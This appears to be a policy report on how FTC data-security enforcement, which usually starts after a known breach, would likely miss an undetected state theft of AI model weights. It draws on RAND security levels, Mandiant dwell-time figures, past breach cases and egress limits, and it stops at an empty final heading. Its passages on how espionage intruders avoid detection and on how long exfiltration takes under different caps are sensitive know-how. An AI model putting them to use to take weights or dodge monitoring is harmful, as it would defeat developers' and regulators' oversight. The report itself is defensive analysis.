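# Breach-triggered FTC enforcement and undetected state theft of AI model weights

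## What the FTC can enforce and what a theft of model weights is

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is the US agency responsible for consumer protection and, together with the Department of Justice, for antitrust. Congress has never passed a general data security law, and since the early 2000s the FTC has filled part of the gap with its older powers over unfair and deceptive business practices. Typically, a company loses its customers' records, the loss becomes known, the FTC investigates, and the company signs a settlement that binds it for years. This enforcement is breach-triggered, meaning that it normally starts only after a security failure becomes known.

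The FTC could in principle also police the security of AI developers. Their most valuable asset is their model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone with a copy can run the model without its developer. Governments with skilled hacking services have good reason to steal weights and hide the theft. If one succeeds, the FTC may have no known breach to prompt an investigation.

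### Deception, unfairness and "reasonable" security

Section 5 of the FTC Act outlaws "unfair or deceptive acts or practices", and the FTC brings its security cases on those two grounds. In an overview of its powers, the FTC (2025) treats a company as deceptive if it says, omits or does something material that would probably mislead a reasonable consumer. A statement is material if it is likely to affect the consumer's choice. In security cases, the company has usually promised customers that it protects their data in a particular way when it does not. The FTC needs evidence of both what the company said and what it did. An AI developer that advertised protections it did not have could count as deceptive if the claim was material.

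An unfairness claim does not require the company to have made a promise. The FTC must show that a practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, that consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and that benefits to consumers or to competition do not outweigh it. A leaked customer database fits this test well, since fraud and identity theft harm the people in the database. Stolen weights fit it less well because they are not a store of customer records, and most of the harm would reach the public indirectly, through whatever the thief did with the model.

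Neither definition fixes how much security is enough. The FTC's standard is "reasonable" security, which it has defined case by case. DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, counted 47 such cases in *"Reasonable" Cybersecurity in Forty-Seven Cases* (2024). The FTC also summarizes its expectations in a guide for businesses, *Start with security*, which covers sensible access controls, strong passwords, encrypted storage and transmission, a segmented and monitored network, secure remote access, checks on service providers, and a procedure for fixing new vulnerabilities. How far a company must go depends on the nature of its business. The FTC said in 2014 that it does not demand perfect security and that a breach alone does not prove a violation.

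The standard's flexibility has caused trouble in court. In 2018 a federal appeals court threw out the FTC's order against LabMD, a medical testing company, because the order required reasonable security without specifying what the company had to do. The Washington Legal Foundation (2019), a group that often sides with business against regulators, observed that the FTC had removed the word "reasonable" from the security provisions in most of its orders. The agency still uses the word in its complaints to describe what a company failed to do.

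### Consent orders and money

FTC investigations are generally not public. If the Commission has "reason to believe" after an investigation that a company has broken the law, it may issue a complaint. A company that settles signs a consent agreement, in which it gives up judicial review but does not admit liability. The Commission takes public comments for 30 days and then decides whether to make the order final.

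Illuminate Education, which makes software for schools, recently went through this process. According to Inside Privacy, a blog by lawyers at the firm Covington, hackers used the login of an employee who had left more than three years earlier and exposed data on more than 10 million students around the turn of 2022. The FTC alleged that Illuminate had stored student data in plain text, left inactive accounts in place, and failed to act on a vendor's warnings from 2020. The settlement requires the company to run a comprehensive security programme, have its chief information security officer certify compliance every year, and notify the FTC of further incidents. According to the law firm Alston & Bird, it must also hire outside assessors at the start and then every two years for ten years. Those assessments are themselves a form of inspection. The privacy group EPIC's *FTC Finalizes Settlement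 with Illuminate Education* (2026) reports that the FTC made the order final in June 2026, which was more than four years after the intrusion.

Ten years is short by past standards. Under a 1995 FTC policy, administrative orders ordinarily run for 20 years, and Google, Meta, Snap, Uber and X are all under orders of that length. Google and Meta also train large AI models, but their orders concern users' personal information. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, told the regulatory news service MLex (2026) that the 20-year default was out of step with other federal enforcers. FTC staff are reviewing the default, with no timetable.

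The Illuminate order includes no fine, which is normal, since a first violation of Section 5 generally carries no civil penalty. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit explains in a note for advertisers that the FTC can seek a penalty when a company breaks an FTC rule or an existing consent order. If the Commission has ruled a practice unlawful in a litigated administrative case, it can also seek penalties from other companies that engage in the practice with actual knowledge that it is unlawful. Consent orders do not count as such rulings, and the FTC settles nearly all its security cases, so it has few litigated rulings to use.

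In 2021 the FTC lost one way of getting money for injured consumers. It had long gone straight to federal court under Section 13(b) of the FTC Act, which authorises injunctions, and asked judges to order repayment as well. According to Justia's summary of *AMG Capital Management, LLC v. Federal Trade Commission* (2021), a district court had ordered a payday lender, Scott Tucker, to pay $1.27 billion in restitution and disgorgement (the surrender of unlawful gains), but the Supreme Court unanimously held that Section 13(b) allowed neither. The Congressional Research Service's *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* lists among the Court's reasons that the section mentions only injunctions. Section 19 of the Act still offers a slower route, in which the FTC must first win an administrative order and then convince a court that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent.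 Merely careless security would rarely meet that standard.

A company's main financial risk comes from breaking an FTC order. Federal regulations set the maximum penalty at $53,088 per violation (eCFR, *Adjustment of civil monetary penalty amounts*, 2025). Agencies normally raise such figures every year for inflation, but the Federal Maritime Commission (2026), in a notice about its own penalties, cited White House budget guidance that there would be no increase for 2026. The Act counts each day of a continuing failure as a separate violation, so a single year-long lapse could cost up to about $19 million, and several lapses could cost several times that. Twitter, now X, came under an FTC order in 2011. The agency later found that the company had targeted advertising using phone numbers and email addresses that users had supplied for account security. Twitter paid $150 million in 2022 and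 received a renewed order, as EPIC (2026) recounts. X has since asked the FTC to set that order aside or to end it at the close of 2026.

A first FTC case against an AI developer with no existing order against it would bring supervision and publicity. Its main financial effect would be to expose the developer to civil penalties for the next lapse.

### What a thief of model weights takes

Developers produce weights, which are stored in a very large file, by running enormous amounts of text and other data through a model and gradually adjusting its numbers until its outputs improve. RAND (2024), a US policy research organisation, focused its report *Securing AI Model Weights* on weights because they combine everything expensive that goes into a model: computing power, data and improvements in method. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million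 for Google's Gemini Ultra.

A thief skips all of that. According to RAND, someone who has the weights needs only computing power and the model's architecture, meaning how the weights fit together, to run the model. In 2024, RAND put the cost of the computing power at under half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). A competent thief might infer the architecture from the structure of the weights.

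"Theft" is a slightly misleading word here, because the intruder copies the weights and leaves the original in place. The developer's service runs as before, and customers notice nothing missing. Illusory Systems, another company that recently settled with the FTC, ran a service for moving digital assets between blockchains. In 2022, attackers exploited a flaw in its code and took more than $100 million, and the owners could see that their money was gone. A developer whose weights have been copied sees no such loss, and it cannot get the copy back even if it learns of the theft.

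A rival state that steals model weights gains time and escapes the developer's supervision. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, warns that a successful theft could erase years of technological advantage and intensify the race between countries. A developer that serves its model over the internet can watch for misuse and cut off an abusive customer, but it cannot do either once the model runs on somebody else's machines. The NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, notes this limit for locally run models in general. Many safeguards are also built into the weights, and the new holder can train them away. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that a thief would not face the reputational, legal and commercial pressures that push developers towards caution.

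A competitor can copy a model's capability without taking its weights by training its own model on the first model's outputs, a method called distillation. It can also try to obtain the ideas behind a model. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* describes such ideas as scattered across code, documents and people's heads, and some of them can be passed on in a short conversation. Weights are easier to guard because they exist as a single digital artifact that a developer can isolate, and a regulator can check whether it has done so.

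The *International AI Safety Report* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025. That is consistent with RAND's 2024 statement that it knew of at least one case, and arguably two, in which a leading model had leaked and could not be recalled. RAND cited press reports about models from Meta and the French company Mistral. Those leaks became known because somebody posted the weights online, which a spy agency would have no reason to do. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the best-resourced state operations they knew of had never become public. The lack of a publicly confirmed theft is therefore weak evidence that no state has stolen weights.

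### RAND's five security levels

People in the field mostly use a scale from the same RAND report to describe how well a developer protects its weights. RAND researchers interviewed 32 experts, listed 38 ways to get at weights, from exploiting unpatched software to bribery and armed break-in, and estimated how feasible each was for five classes of attacker. They then worked out the security level (SL) a defender would need against each class. The levels are cumulative, so a system at SL4 also has all the safeguards of SL1 to SL3.

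| Level | Attacker the level is meant to stop | Examples of added safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, including hobbyist hackers and untargeted mass attacks | Access controls, multifactor authentication |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts of moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, mandatory outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, industrial spies and insiders such as disgruntled employees | Interfaces that make weights hard to copy, an insider-threat programme, two independent layers of security |
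| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies, which can run more than 100 a year | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers |
| SL5 | The handful of operations that the most capable states treat as top priorities | A completely isolated network for stored weights, protection equal to that for top-secret intelligence, eight independent layers |

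RAND describes SL1 to SL4 as "likely" to thwart the attackers they are designed to stop, but SL5 only as a level at which one could plausibly claim to thwart most of them. In 2024 it judged SL5 not yet possible. Its experts agreed closely about the lower levels but hardly at all about the upper ones. Some thought the SL3 safeguards would hold against anyone, while others thought that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. In May 2026, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, the first version of a detailed standard for AI data centres. Some developers have committed to security against crime syndicates and insiders, which corresponds to SL3, and others have made no public commitment.

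The practices the FTC recommends, such as passwords, access controls, encryption and vendor checks, belong mostly to SL1 and SL2 on this scale. The agency fits its standard to the business and could expect more of a company with more to lose, but its general guide does not cover isolated networks or hardware limits on outgoing data. A developer could follow the whole guide and still have its weights stolen by a state.

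### The links between a theft and a penalty

Before breach-triggered enforcement can punish a developer over stolen weights, several things have to happen in order:

1. Somebody notices the theft.
2. Somebody outside the company learns of it, whether a government agency, customers or the press.
3. The FTC opens an investigation.
4. The FTC proves a violation, which means inadequate security or a misleading claim about it, since a theft alone proves neither.
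5. A penalty follows, for which the FTC will usually need an earlier order that the company has broken.

Discussions of state hacking often add attribution to such a list, meaning that someone must also establish who carried out the intrusion. A government needs to know this before it can impose sanctions or bring an indictment. Section 5, however, concerns the company's conduct, and neither deception nor unfairness, as the FTC defines them, depends on who the intruder was. Whether attribution belongs in the chain remains to be tested.

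## How FTC security investigations begin

Section 5 lets FTC staff investigate a company's security at any time, even if there has been no breach. But only a few dozen people work in the division that handles privacy and security cases, according to DFRLab, and they typically finish a few such cases a year. They have to be selective, and they mostly pursue problems that somebody else has brought to light. If someone secretly copied a model's weights, FTC staff would have very little evidence to prompt an investigation.

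### Where the FTC gets its leads

In 2015 Mark Eichorn of the FTC wrote a post telling companies what a security investigation involves. The blogger Dissent (2015) reposted it on DataBreaches.net in *If the FTC comes to call*. Eichorn wrote that an investigation can begin with press coverage, a complaint from a consumer or another business, or a request from Congress or another part of government. The FTC can also start one on its own initiative. In a 2017 post about investigations it had closed, the FTC added that its staff read about breaches and possible vulnerabilities in the press, sometimes come across claims by supposed insiders, and follow the work of security researchers, some of whom bring flaws to them directly.

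In a report to Congress on ransomware and other attacks, the FTC (2026) wrote that security cases rarely begin with consumer complaints. Consumers usually don't know how their data got out, and many never complain to the government. The agency often learns of a breach from the media or from the company itself, and may then investigate. Complaints help more later, as evidence of how a breach affected people.

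Most of the sources that prompt FTC security investigations would not reveal an undetected theft of model weights. Customers would have nothing to complain about, reporters would need a leak, and a company can report only a theft it has discovered. Another government agency is a more likely source, since an intelligence service might learn of the theft by spying on the thief, but it would have to be willing to share what it knew with a consumer protection agency.

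The remaining way an investigation can begin is on the FTC's own initiative. *FTC Privacy Enforcement in 2026 and Beyond*, by the lawyers Freeman and Bowling (2026), describes a recent example in AI. In September 2025 the FTC opened an inquiry into what seven chatbot providers do to protect children and teenagers. It did not need to accuse any of them of breaking the law first. But the inquiry came some months after a 16-year-old took his own life following conversations with ChatGPT, so here too the FTC acted after a known harm. By May 2026 the inquiry had led to no enforcement action.

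FTC staff might not see even a widely reported theft of model weights as a matter for the agency. Eichorn said that when staff ask a company about the harm from a breach, they care about consumer information, "not its IP portfolio, trade secrets" or other losses that don't concern consumers. Model weights are a clear example of a trade secret. His remark is eleven years old and does not bind the Commission, and a deception case over a developer's security claims would not depend on what the thief took. But the remark is a fair guide to what staff are used to looking for.

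### From a first look to a complaint

Investigations usually start informally. Staff read what is publicly available about the company and may simply contact it, and sometimes the matter ends there. If not, they open a full investigation, often by sending a civil investigative demand, which works much like a subpoena, for documents, written answers or testimony. According to Eichorn, they may ask for:

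- audits and risk assessments by the company or its service providers
- the company's written security plan
- its privacy policies and any other promises to consumers about security
- employee handbooks and training materials

They may also interview the employees who know the company's security best, and collect information from outside experts, consumers, vendors and banks.

Staff then compare what the company says about its security with what it does. They judge whether its practices are reasonable given the amount and sensitivity of the consumer data it holds, the size and complexity of its business, and the cost of better tools. If they conclude that the company has probably broken the law, they recommend that the Commission bring a case or try to negotiate a settlement with the company.

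None of these steps depends on a breach. For example, an AI developer's internal risk assessments might include warnings from its engineers that a skilled intruder could copy the weights undetected. The FTC could demand those documents whether or not anyone had stolen the weights, but it would first need a reason to ask for them.

Most investigations seem to end without a case. Eichorn wrote that the FTC closes more cases than it brings, because a company's practices often turn out to be reasonable on balance despite a breach or other problem. The law firm AGG's *Defending a Data Breach Investigation by the Federal Trade Commission* reports that, as of August 2016, the FTC had litigated two breach cases, settled more than 50, and closed many more without action.

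The 2017 post explains why FTC staff decide not to pursue some companies. Often the company had followed the basics in *Start with security*, such as training employees and fixing vulnerabilities promptly. Sometimes a news story about a breach had left out that the company had encrypted the data. A small business might have held only a little data, none of it sensitive, so a case would have wasted the agency's resources. Some matters suited another agency better. Staff also tend not to pursue a flaw if the risk to consumers is "more theoretical than likely". The FTC's example was a flaw in a mobile device that a hacker could exploit only with highly sophisticated tools and physical possession of the consumer's phone.

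An FTC lawyer could easily apply this reasoning to model weights. Espionage against an AI developer looks like a matter for the FBI or the intelligence agencies, and a weakness that only a skilled state team could exploit somewhat resembles the mobile device flaw, at least until one does. The comparison isn't exact, because a hacker who needs to hold each victim's phone can't do much damage, while a state has the tools and the motive to steal weights. Still, an investigator busy with several ordinary breaches would have a respectable reason not to investigate the developer.

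The FTC could have already examined a leading AI developer's security and closed the investigation without outsiders knowing, since it does not name even the companies it has cleared unless it publishes a closing letter. This secrecy also makes it hard to measure how investigations begin, because, apart from those letters, the public sees only the investigations that end in a case.

### How often a breach comes first

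The FTC has brought more than 90 security actions. It told Congress that in many of them, but not all, it had alleged that poor security led to a breach, hack or other attack, but it gave no breakdown. DFRLab's study of 47 cases comes closest to a sortable list. DFRLab started with 306 cases that the FTC had tagged as consumer protection and "privacy and security". It kept those that rested on Section 5 alone and involved either a vulnerability in an information system or an outsider's compromise of one. It classified them by what each company had done wrong, not by what brought the company to the FTC's attention.

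The table below partially sorts DFRLab's 47 cases and three later ones, against GoDaddy in January 2025 and against Illuminate and Illusory in December 2025, by what had come to light. The sorting relies on descriptions of the cases by DFRLab, the FTC and law firms, not on a reading of every complaint. The first row holds cases where at least one description mentions an intrusion, theft or exposure that had already happened. The second row holds cases where the descriptions mention only a weakness or a false claim. The last row holds cases that the descriptions leave unclear.

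| What had come to light | Cases | Number |
|---|---|---|
| An intrusion, theft or exposure of data | DSW, Guidance Software, Reed Elsevier, Wyndham, ASUSTeK, Uber, ClixSense, InfoTrax, Chegg, Drizly, Global Tel*Link, Blackbaud, GoDaddy, Illuminate, Illusory | 15 |
| A weakness or false claim only | Microsoft, Fandango, Credit Karma, BLU Products, 1Health.io | 5 |
| Unclear | All others | 30 |

Of the 20 cases that can be sorted, 15 (three quarters) involved a known breach. That fits the common view that FTC security cases usually begin with one, but the figure is uncertain. Thirty cases remain unsorted, and people who summarise a case are more likely to mention a dramatic breach than to say there wasn't one. The FTC also seldom names the trigger in its complaints. It describes what the company did wrong, so a breach mentioned in a complaint may not be what first drew its attention. The figure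 also depends on DFRLab's selection, which left out physical theft, careless disposal of records and insider threats, along with every case that rested partly on another law.

The companies in the recent cases, GoDaddy, Illuminate and Illusory, had all suffered breaches. So had Verkada, a security camera company that the FTC pursued in 2024. Verkada is outside the count because the agency also charged it under the law on marketing emails. There seems to be little to add from 2026. In May, Freeman and Bowling featured only the Illuminate and Illusory cases under data security, and the four federal actions that the law firm Wiley highlighted in its August newsletter, *Wiley Consumer Protection Download* (2026), concern children's privacy, fees, marketing and credit repair. Some caution is needed because the FTC's report to Congress was about cyberattacks and so drew its examples from companies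 that had suffered one.

The five cases in the second row show that the FTC can act with no known theft. Somebody still had to notice the weakness or false claim, and often that was probably an outsider. DFRLab found five complaints that faulted a company for lacking a proper process for handling outsiders' vulnerability reports. The FTC would have had less reason to raise this failure if nobody had been trying to report vulnerabilities.

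The case against LabMD, a medical testing company, began with a tip from another business. According to DFRLab, a LabMD employee installed a file-sharing program in 2005 and unintentionally exposed a file with information on 9,300 patients. A company called Tiversa obtained the file in 2008 and asked LabMD for payment to fix the problem. When LabMD refused, Tiversa took the file to the FTC. There was no evidence that anyone else had opened it. The FTC can therefore start a case without a criminal or a news report, but in this one it needed someone who had seen the exposed data and had a motive to report it. A spy agency that has copied a model's weights has a strong motive to keep the theft secret.

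### What a known breach gives investigators

A known breach draws the FTC's attention to a company and supplies much of the evidence for a case, including a date. Hackers were inside Illuminate's cloud databases for 13 days around the turn of 2022, according to Freeman and Bowling, so investigators could compare the company's protections at that time with what it was telling school districts. The date also lets investigators measure how long the company took to respond. Inside Privacy lists a failure to tell the districts about the breach in time, contrary to the company's own commitments, among the charges against Illuminate.

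The intruder's route then shows which control failed. In the FTC's case against Blackbaud, which hosts data for other organisations, a hacker got into one customer's database in 2020 and moved freely from there through several of Blackbaud's systems, which pointed to a lack of barriers between them. The hacker went unnoticed for three months, which pointed to poor monitoring, and much of the stolen data was unencrypted. Without a breach, an investigator would face a long list of imperfect practices, as at any large company, and would have to argue about which of them mattered. Knowing the failure also helps the FTC write an order that a court will enforce. Since the LabMD ruling, its orders have named specific safeguards, and DFRLab found that these often correspond to the failure the company had suffered.

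A breach also usually leaves a forensic record in the company's logs and its own investigators' reports. Eichorn wrote that after a breach, staff will probably ask what happened, what protections were in place and how the company responded. Staff also look more favorably on a company that reported the breach to law enforcement and cooperated, so a developer that discovered a theft of its weights and called the FBI could expect some credit. The record is sometimes thin because the company kept poor logs. GoDaddy had several major breaches between 2019 and 2022, and the FTC alleged that it had failed to log and monitor security events adequately. Poor logging can help hide a breach, but these breaches had come to light, so the FTC could use the poor logging against the company.

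Finally, a breach produces victims, and an unfairness case depends on injury to consumers. The person who broke into Verkada's network could watch more than 150,000 of its customers' cameras live and, according to the FTC, looked at patients in psychiatric hospitals and women's health clinics. The FTC counted $186 million in consumer losses at Illusory. Injury is harder to prove without such facts. In the LabMD case, an administrative judge dismissed the complaint because the FTC had not shown that the exposed file had harmed anyone or was likely to. The commissioners overruled the judge, and the appeals court never decided whether exposure alone counts as injury.

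A developer that discovered a theft of its weights could tell the FTC when and how it happened and provide a record of it, but could identify hardly any injured consumers. The lack of injured consumers would weaken a deception case less than an unfairness case, and the details of the break-in could help prove that the developer's security claims were false.

Even with this help, the FTC is slow. It filed its complaint against Blackbaud in February 2024, more than three years after the intrusion, and took about as long with Verkada and Illusory. With Illuminate it took nearly four years. It acted against GoDaddy in January 2025, and the last breach in that complaint dates from 2022. A stolen AI model would probably be well out of date by the time the FTC brought a case over it.

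State authorities also respond to known breaches, and their actions can cost a company more than the FTC's. The FTC took no money from Illuminate, but the attorneys general of California, Connecticut and New York obtained $5.1 million in penalties over the same incident, as Freeman and Bowling point out.

### Breach notices that go to the FTC

Some companies must report certain breaches to the FTC, so the agency doesn't have to rely on the news to learn of them. For example, the FTC issued the Health Breach Notification Rule in 2009 for businesses that keep people's health records but aren't covered by HIPAA, the main US law on medical privacy. After a breach of unsecured, identifiable health information, these businesses must notify the people affected, the FTC and in some cases the media, as Inside Privacy's *FTC adopts policy statement on privacy breaches by health apps* explains. Their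 service providers must notify them of breaches. A breach need not involve a hacker, so a company that passes health information to a data broker without the user's permission may also have to report it.

In 2021 the FTC voted three to two to declare that the rule covered ordinary health apps, which had long been in dispute, and warned of fines of $43,792 per violation per day. The FTC's amended *Health Breach Notification Rule* (2024) clarified how the duty to notify applies to health apps and similar products and expanded what companies must tell consumers.

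On 9 September 2026 the FTC unanimously withdrew its 2021 statement but left the amended breach notification rule in place, so health apps should continue to send breach notices. The FTC said that the statement had provided "minimal benefit", that later rulemaking had superseded it, and that withdrawing it fitted the White House's policy of deregulation. That rulemaking was the 2024 update, according to *FTC rescinds policy statement extending breach notification rule to apps, devices*, a notice from ASHE, a society of health care engineers. Johnson (2026) reported the decision under the headline *FTC rescinds policy requiring health apps to notify customers after a breach*, which could leave readers thinking that the apps no longer have to report breaches.

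Lenders, mortgage brokers and other non-bank financial companies have a similar duty under the FTC's Safeguards Rule. Since May 2024 they have had to notify the agency within 30 days of discovering that someone has acquired unencrypted information on 500 or more consumers without authorisation.

An FTC order may require a company to report breaches to the agency. Illuminate, an ed tech firm, must tell the FTC whenever it notifies another government body of a breach of consumers' personal information, according to Bloomberg Government's *FTC Orders Ed Tech Firm to Secure Data After Student Data Breach* (2025). The FTC told Congress that other companies occasionally come forward voluntarily.

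The mandatory notices all concern information about people. An AI developer whose health product stores users' medical records might have to notify the FTC if those records were breached. If an intruder copied only the model's weights, the developer would not have to notify the agency under either rule or under an order like Illuminate's.

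## Whether a developer would notice the theft

A theft can lead to a penalty only if somebody notices it, and the developer's own security staff are the obvious candidates. How well companies detect intrusions can be partly measured, because the specialists they hire after a break-in publish figures on how each one was discovered. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) covers the Google-owned firm's 2025 investigations. The median time between an intruder's entry and the discovery of the intrusion, called the dwell time, was 14 days, up from 11 the year before.

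### What investigators found in 2025

The two-week figure is fairly short in large part because ransomware gangs reveal the break-in themselves when they demand money to unlock a company's files. Across all of Mandiant's cases, 14% of victims learned of the intrusion from the attacker, 34% from another outsider, and 52% through their own efforts. That last share was up from 43% in 2024, so companies seem to be getting better at watching their own networks.

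A spy agency does not tell its victim about a theft to demand a ransom, so the relevant intrusions are those in which the attacker did not contact the victim. Victims discovered about 60% of these themselves and learned of the other 40% from outsiders. Intruders had been present for a median of 25 days when an outsider reported them, compared with nine days when the victim found them.

The median dwell time was 122 days for both espionage groups and North Koreans who take remote IT jobs under false identities. Both do best by staying unnoticed.

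The intruders who used BRICKSTORM went undetected even longer. BRICKSTORM is a backdoor, a program that lets an intruder return at will. In 2025, Google's researchers linked it to a suspected Chinese espionage group whose targets included American law firms and technology companies. Mandiant reports an average dwell time of 393 days in these cases. Because this is an average rather than a median, a few very long intrusions may have raised it, but many of the victims must still have had an intruder in their network for most of a year.

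According to *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), such intrusions are hard to find because the groups behind them put their malware on routers, VPN gateways and similar network equipment, which cannot run the detection software that companies install on laptops and servers. The malware sits in the device's memory, and the device has little storage for logs, so investigators often find few traces even when they know where to look.

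Many companies also delete their logs after 90 days. If such a company discovers a BRICKSTORM intruder on day 393, it will have lost the logs for roughly the first ten months, including any that showed how the intruder got in. Some intruders clear the logs themselves. Mandiant warns that companies without these logs may have to assume the worst about what the intruder took, because they cannot prove otherwise.

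An AI developer could therefore discover a state attacker in its network and not know whether the attacker had taken the model weights. Even a discovery made a year late could prompt an FTC investigation. But the investigators would have much less evidence than they had against companies like Illuminate, the school software firm, where they knew on which 13 days the hackers were inside the network.

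### The intrusions that nobody finds

These figures cover only intrusions that somebody eventually found. Suppose hackers break into 100 companies and only 40 ever find out. If the median dwell time is 14 days, about 20 of those 40 found the intruder within two weeks. The calculation leaves out the other 60 because they have no discovery date.

Of all 100 companies, only a fifth caught the intruder within two weeks, and most never did. The published median would still be 14 days because it leaves out undiscovered intrusions, and it would be the same whether there were none of those or 600.

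Changes from year to year are hard to interpret for the same reason. If investigators learned to recognise a well-hidden backdoor, ten more of the 100 companies might discover intruders who had been there for a year. The median dwell time would rise even though defenders had improved, finding 50 intrusions instead of 40. Something like this may have happened in 2025. Mandiant attributes the rise in the median from 11 to 14 days largely to long-running espionage and North Korean cases, and espionage groups made up 16% of the groups it observed, up from 8%. There may have been more spying, companies may have caught more of it, or both.

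Nobody knows how many intrusions go undiscovered. Most of the top state operations known to RAND's experts never became public, but some victims may have noticed and kept quiet. Intrusions seem more likely to go undiscovered when the intruder is skilled, patient and content to copy data without damaging anything, and a state attacker after model weights would be all three. Even the 122-day figure is probably too low for such an attacker, because it comes from spies who got caught.

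### How three intrusions came to light

InfoTrax Systems, a Utah company that ran back-office software for direct-sales businesses, is an extreme example of failing to notice a breach. According to the FTC's 2019 complaint, a hacker first got into its network in May 2014 and came back more than 20 times over the next 22 months. In March 2016 the hacker took personal information on about a million people. InfoTrax found out a few days later, when it got an alert that one of its servers had run out of space because a large data archive the hacker had built there had filled the disk.

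InfoTrax had no working system for detecting intruders, which the FTC listed among the company's failures. It learned of the breach through a side effect that a more careful hacker would have avoided. An AI developer would be unwise to count on a similar accident. Developers save copies of a model repeatedly during training, so their storage already holds many very large files, and another would attract less attention than the one at InfoTrax did.

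SolarWinds was a much harder case. The company sold network management software called Orion to large businesses and government agencies. Hackers whom the US government later identified as Russian intelligence got into the system SolarWinds used to build Orion and added a backdoor to its updates. Starting in March 2020, up to 18,000 customers downloaded an infected version. The hackers went on to target a small fraction of them, including nine federal agencies and about 100 companies.

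FireEye, a SolarWinds customer and security company that then owned Mandiant, discovered the intrusion nine months later. SolarWinds had not noticed it. A member of FireEye's security team saw that an employee's account had a second phone registered for logging in and called the employee, who had not registered it. FireEye's investigators, who were among the best in the industry, then traced the intrusion to Orion.

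*Wired* reported in 2023 that the Justice Department had noticed odd behavior on a server running Orion in May 2020, more than six months before FireEye's discovery. The department brought in Mandiant, and SolarWinds also investigated, but none of them understood what they were seeing. A developer can likewise see a sign of theft and explain it away, particularly if its staff see dozens of odd but harmless events a week.

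In 2023, hackers based in China read the email of senior American officials, including the commerce secretary, in Microsoft's cloud. They got into the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 people. Here too a customer raised the alarm. The State Department paid for a more expensive licence that included detailed logs of who had opened which messages, and its security staff had written a rule to flag unusual access. The rule triggered an alert on 15 June, about a month after the intrusion began, and the department told Microsoft the next day. Customers on cheaper licences did not have those logs.

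This last case resembles a theft of weights in that the hackers stole a sensitive file. It was a signing key, a small secret file that Microsoft used to vouch for people logging in, and it let the hackers forge logins. Microsoft had created the key in 2016. In 2024 the Cyber Safety Review Board, a federal panel that examined the incident, reported that Microsoft still did not know how or when the hackers had obtained it, even though Microsoft is one of the world's largest technology companies and had a big security team and every reason to find out. It knew about the theft only because the hackers had used the key on a customer who was watching for intrusions.

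### Why stolen weights give less away than stolen cards

Payment card theft tends to be discovered in the same way, because a stolen card number is worthless until somebody spends money with it. When a bank sees a rush of fraudulent charges, it can check where the affected customers all shopped recently. In late 2013, hackers took about 40 million card numbers from the American retailer Target. On 12 December, roughly two weeks after the hackers had begun collecting the numbers, the Justice Department told Target about suspicious activity on cards used in its shops. Target's own security software had already raised several alerts, according to a Senate committee's staff, but the company had not acted on them and learned of the theft through the fraud.

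A government that stole a model's weights could run the model in its own data centre, for its own analysts or weapons researchers, without having to touch the developer's network again. This would not produce the suspicious charges that alert banks and customers to other data thefts. The Microsoft hackers, by contrast, had to return to Microsoft's servers to benefit from the key, which is how the State Department caught them.

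A careless or greedy thief might still reveal the theft by passing the model to a company that sold access to it, or somebody might post the weights online, which is how the earlier leaks from Meta and Mistral became known. The developer could then compare the suspicious model's answers with those of its own. But similar answers could also result from distillation, in which one model is trained on another's outputs. Anthropic already accuses others of doing this to its models on a large scale, and *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the company's latest safety disclosures, notes that Anthropic considers roughly 10,000 transcripts enough for a successful distillation attack. If a foreign model sounded like Claude, distillation would be the first explanation people considered, and usually the right one.

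An intelligence agency might also learn of the theft through its own spying. Otherwise, the developer's chance of noticing depends mostly on what it can see while the intruder is in its network and transferring the weights out.

### Limits on outgoing data

At that stage, the defender has an advantage that the victims in the earlier cases lacked. A signing key fits in a few lines of text, and millions of card numbers fit on a memory stick, but the weights of a leading model take up terabytes (TB, a million megabytes each). A developer can set egress limits, which cap how fast data leaves the systems that hold the weights. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic lists these limits first among its notable controls and says they make the theft of "multi-terabyte model weights" slower and easier to detect.

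Transferring one terabyte takes about 28 hours at 10 megabytes (MB) per second and about 116 days at 100 kilobytes (KB) per second.

| Cap on outgoing data | Time for 1 TB | Time for 3 TB |
|---|---|---|
| 10 MB per second | 28 hours | 3.5 days |
| 1 MB per second | 12 days | 35 days |
| 100 KB per second | 116 days | 347 days |

With the loosest cap in the table, an intruder would finish copying long before the typical victim in Mandiant's figures noticed anything. With the tightest, the intruder would need to go unnoticed for about four months to copy even the smaller file. That is close to the median of 122 days for espionage cases, so in nearly half of those cases the victim discovered the intruder before a copy of that size could have finished. The defender's real odds should be somewhat better, because the comparison assumes that copying starts on the day of entry, and intruders normally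 need time to find what they want. But the 122-day median leaves out spies who were never caught, and the average BRICKSTORM intruder stayed longer than any of the times in the table.

The cap also makes a theft easier to notice, because data flowing out continuously for months should stand out, especially from a system that has few legitimate reasons to send anything. If the developer interrupts the transfer, the partial copy is worth much less than a whole one. Egress limits are an unusually attractive defence because they depend on the size of the file and don't require the developer to recognise the intruder or guess the way in.

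Limits on outbound data are harder to apply because a developer has to move weights between data centres to serve its customers, and the service sends out a lot of data. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in early 2024 that the company was generating about 100 billion words a day. At six bytes per word, that is around 600 gigabytes a day, or 7 MB per second, so a cap of 100 KB per second on the whole service would have shut it down. The developer has to put the tight limits around the places that store and run the weights, with separate rules for each, and get them right at every new data centre.

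The cap also has to hold when an intruder already has some control over the network. Anthropic describes its limits as "network-level restrictions", whereas RAND's SL4 calls for limits in hardware, which an intruder cannot loosen by changing a setting. Anthropic's February report gives no figure for the speed the cap allows, so a reader cannot tell whether the company would have a day or a year to notice a theft.

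### Where the leading developers stand

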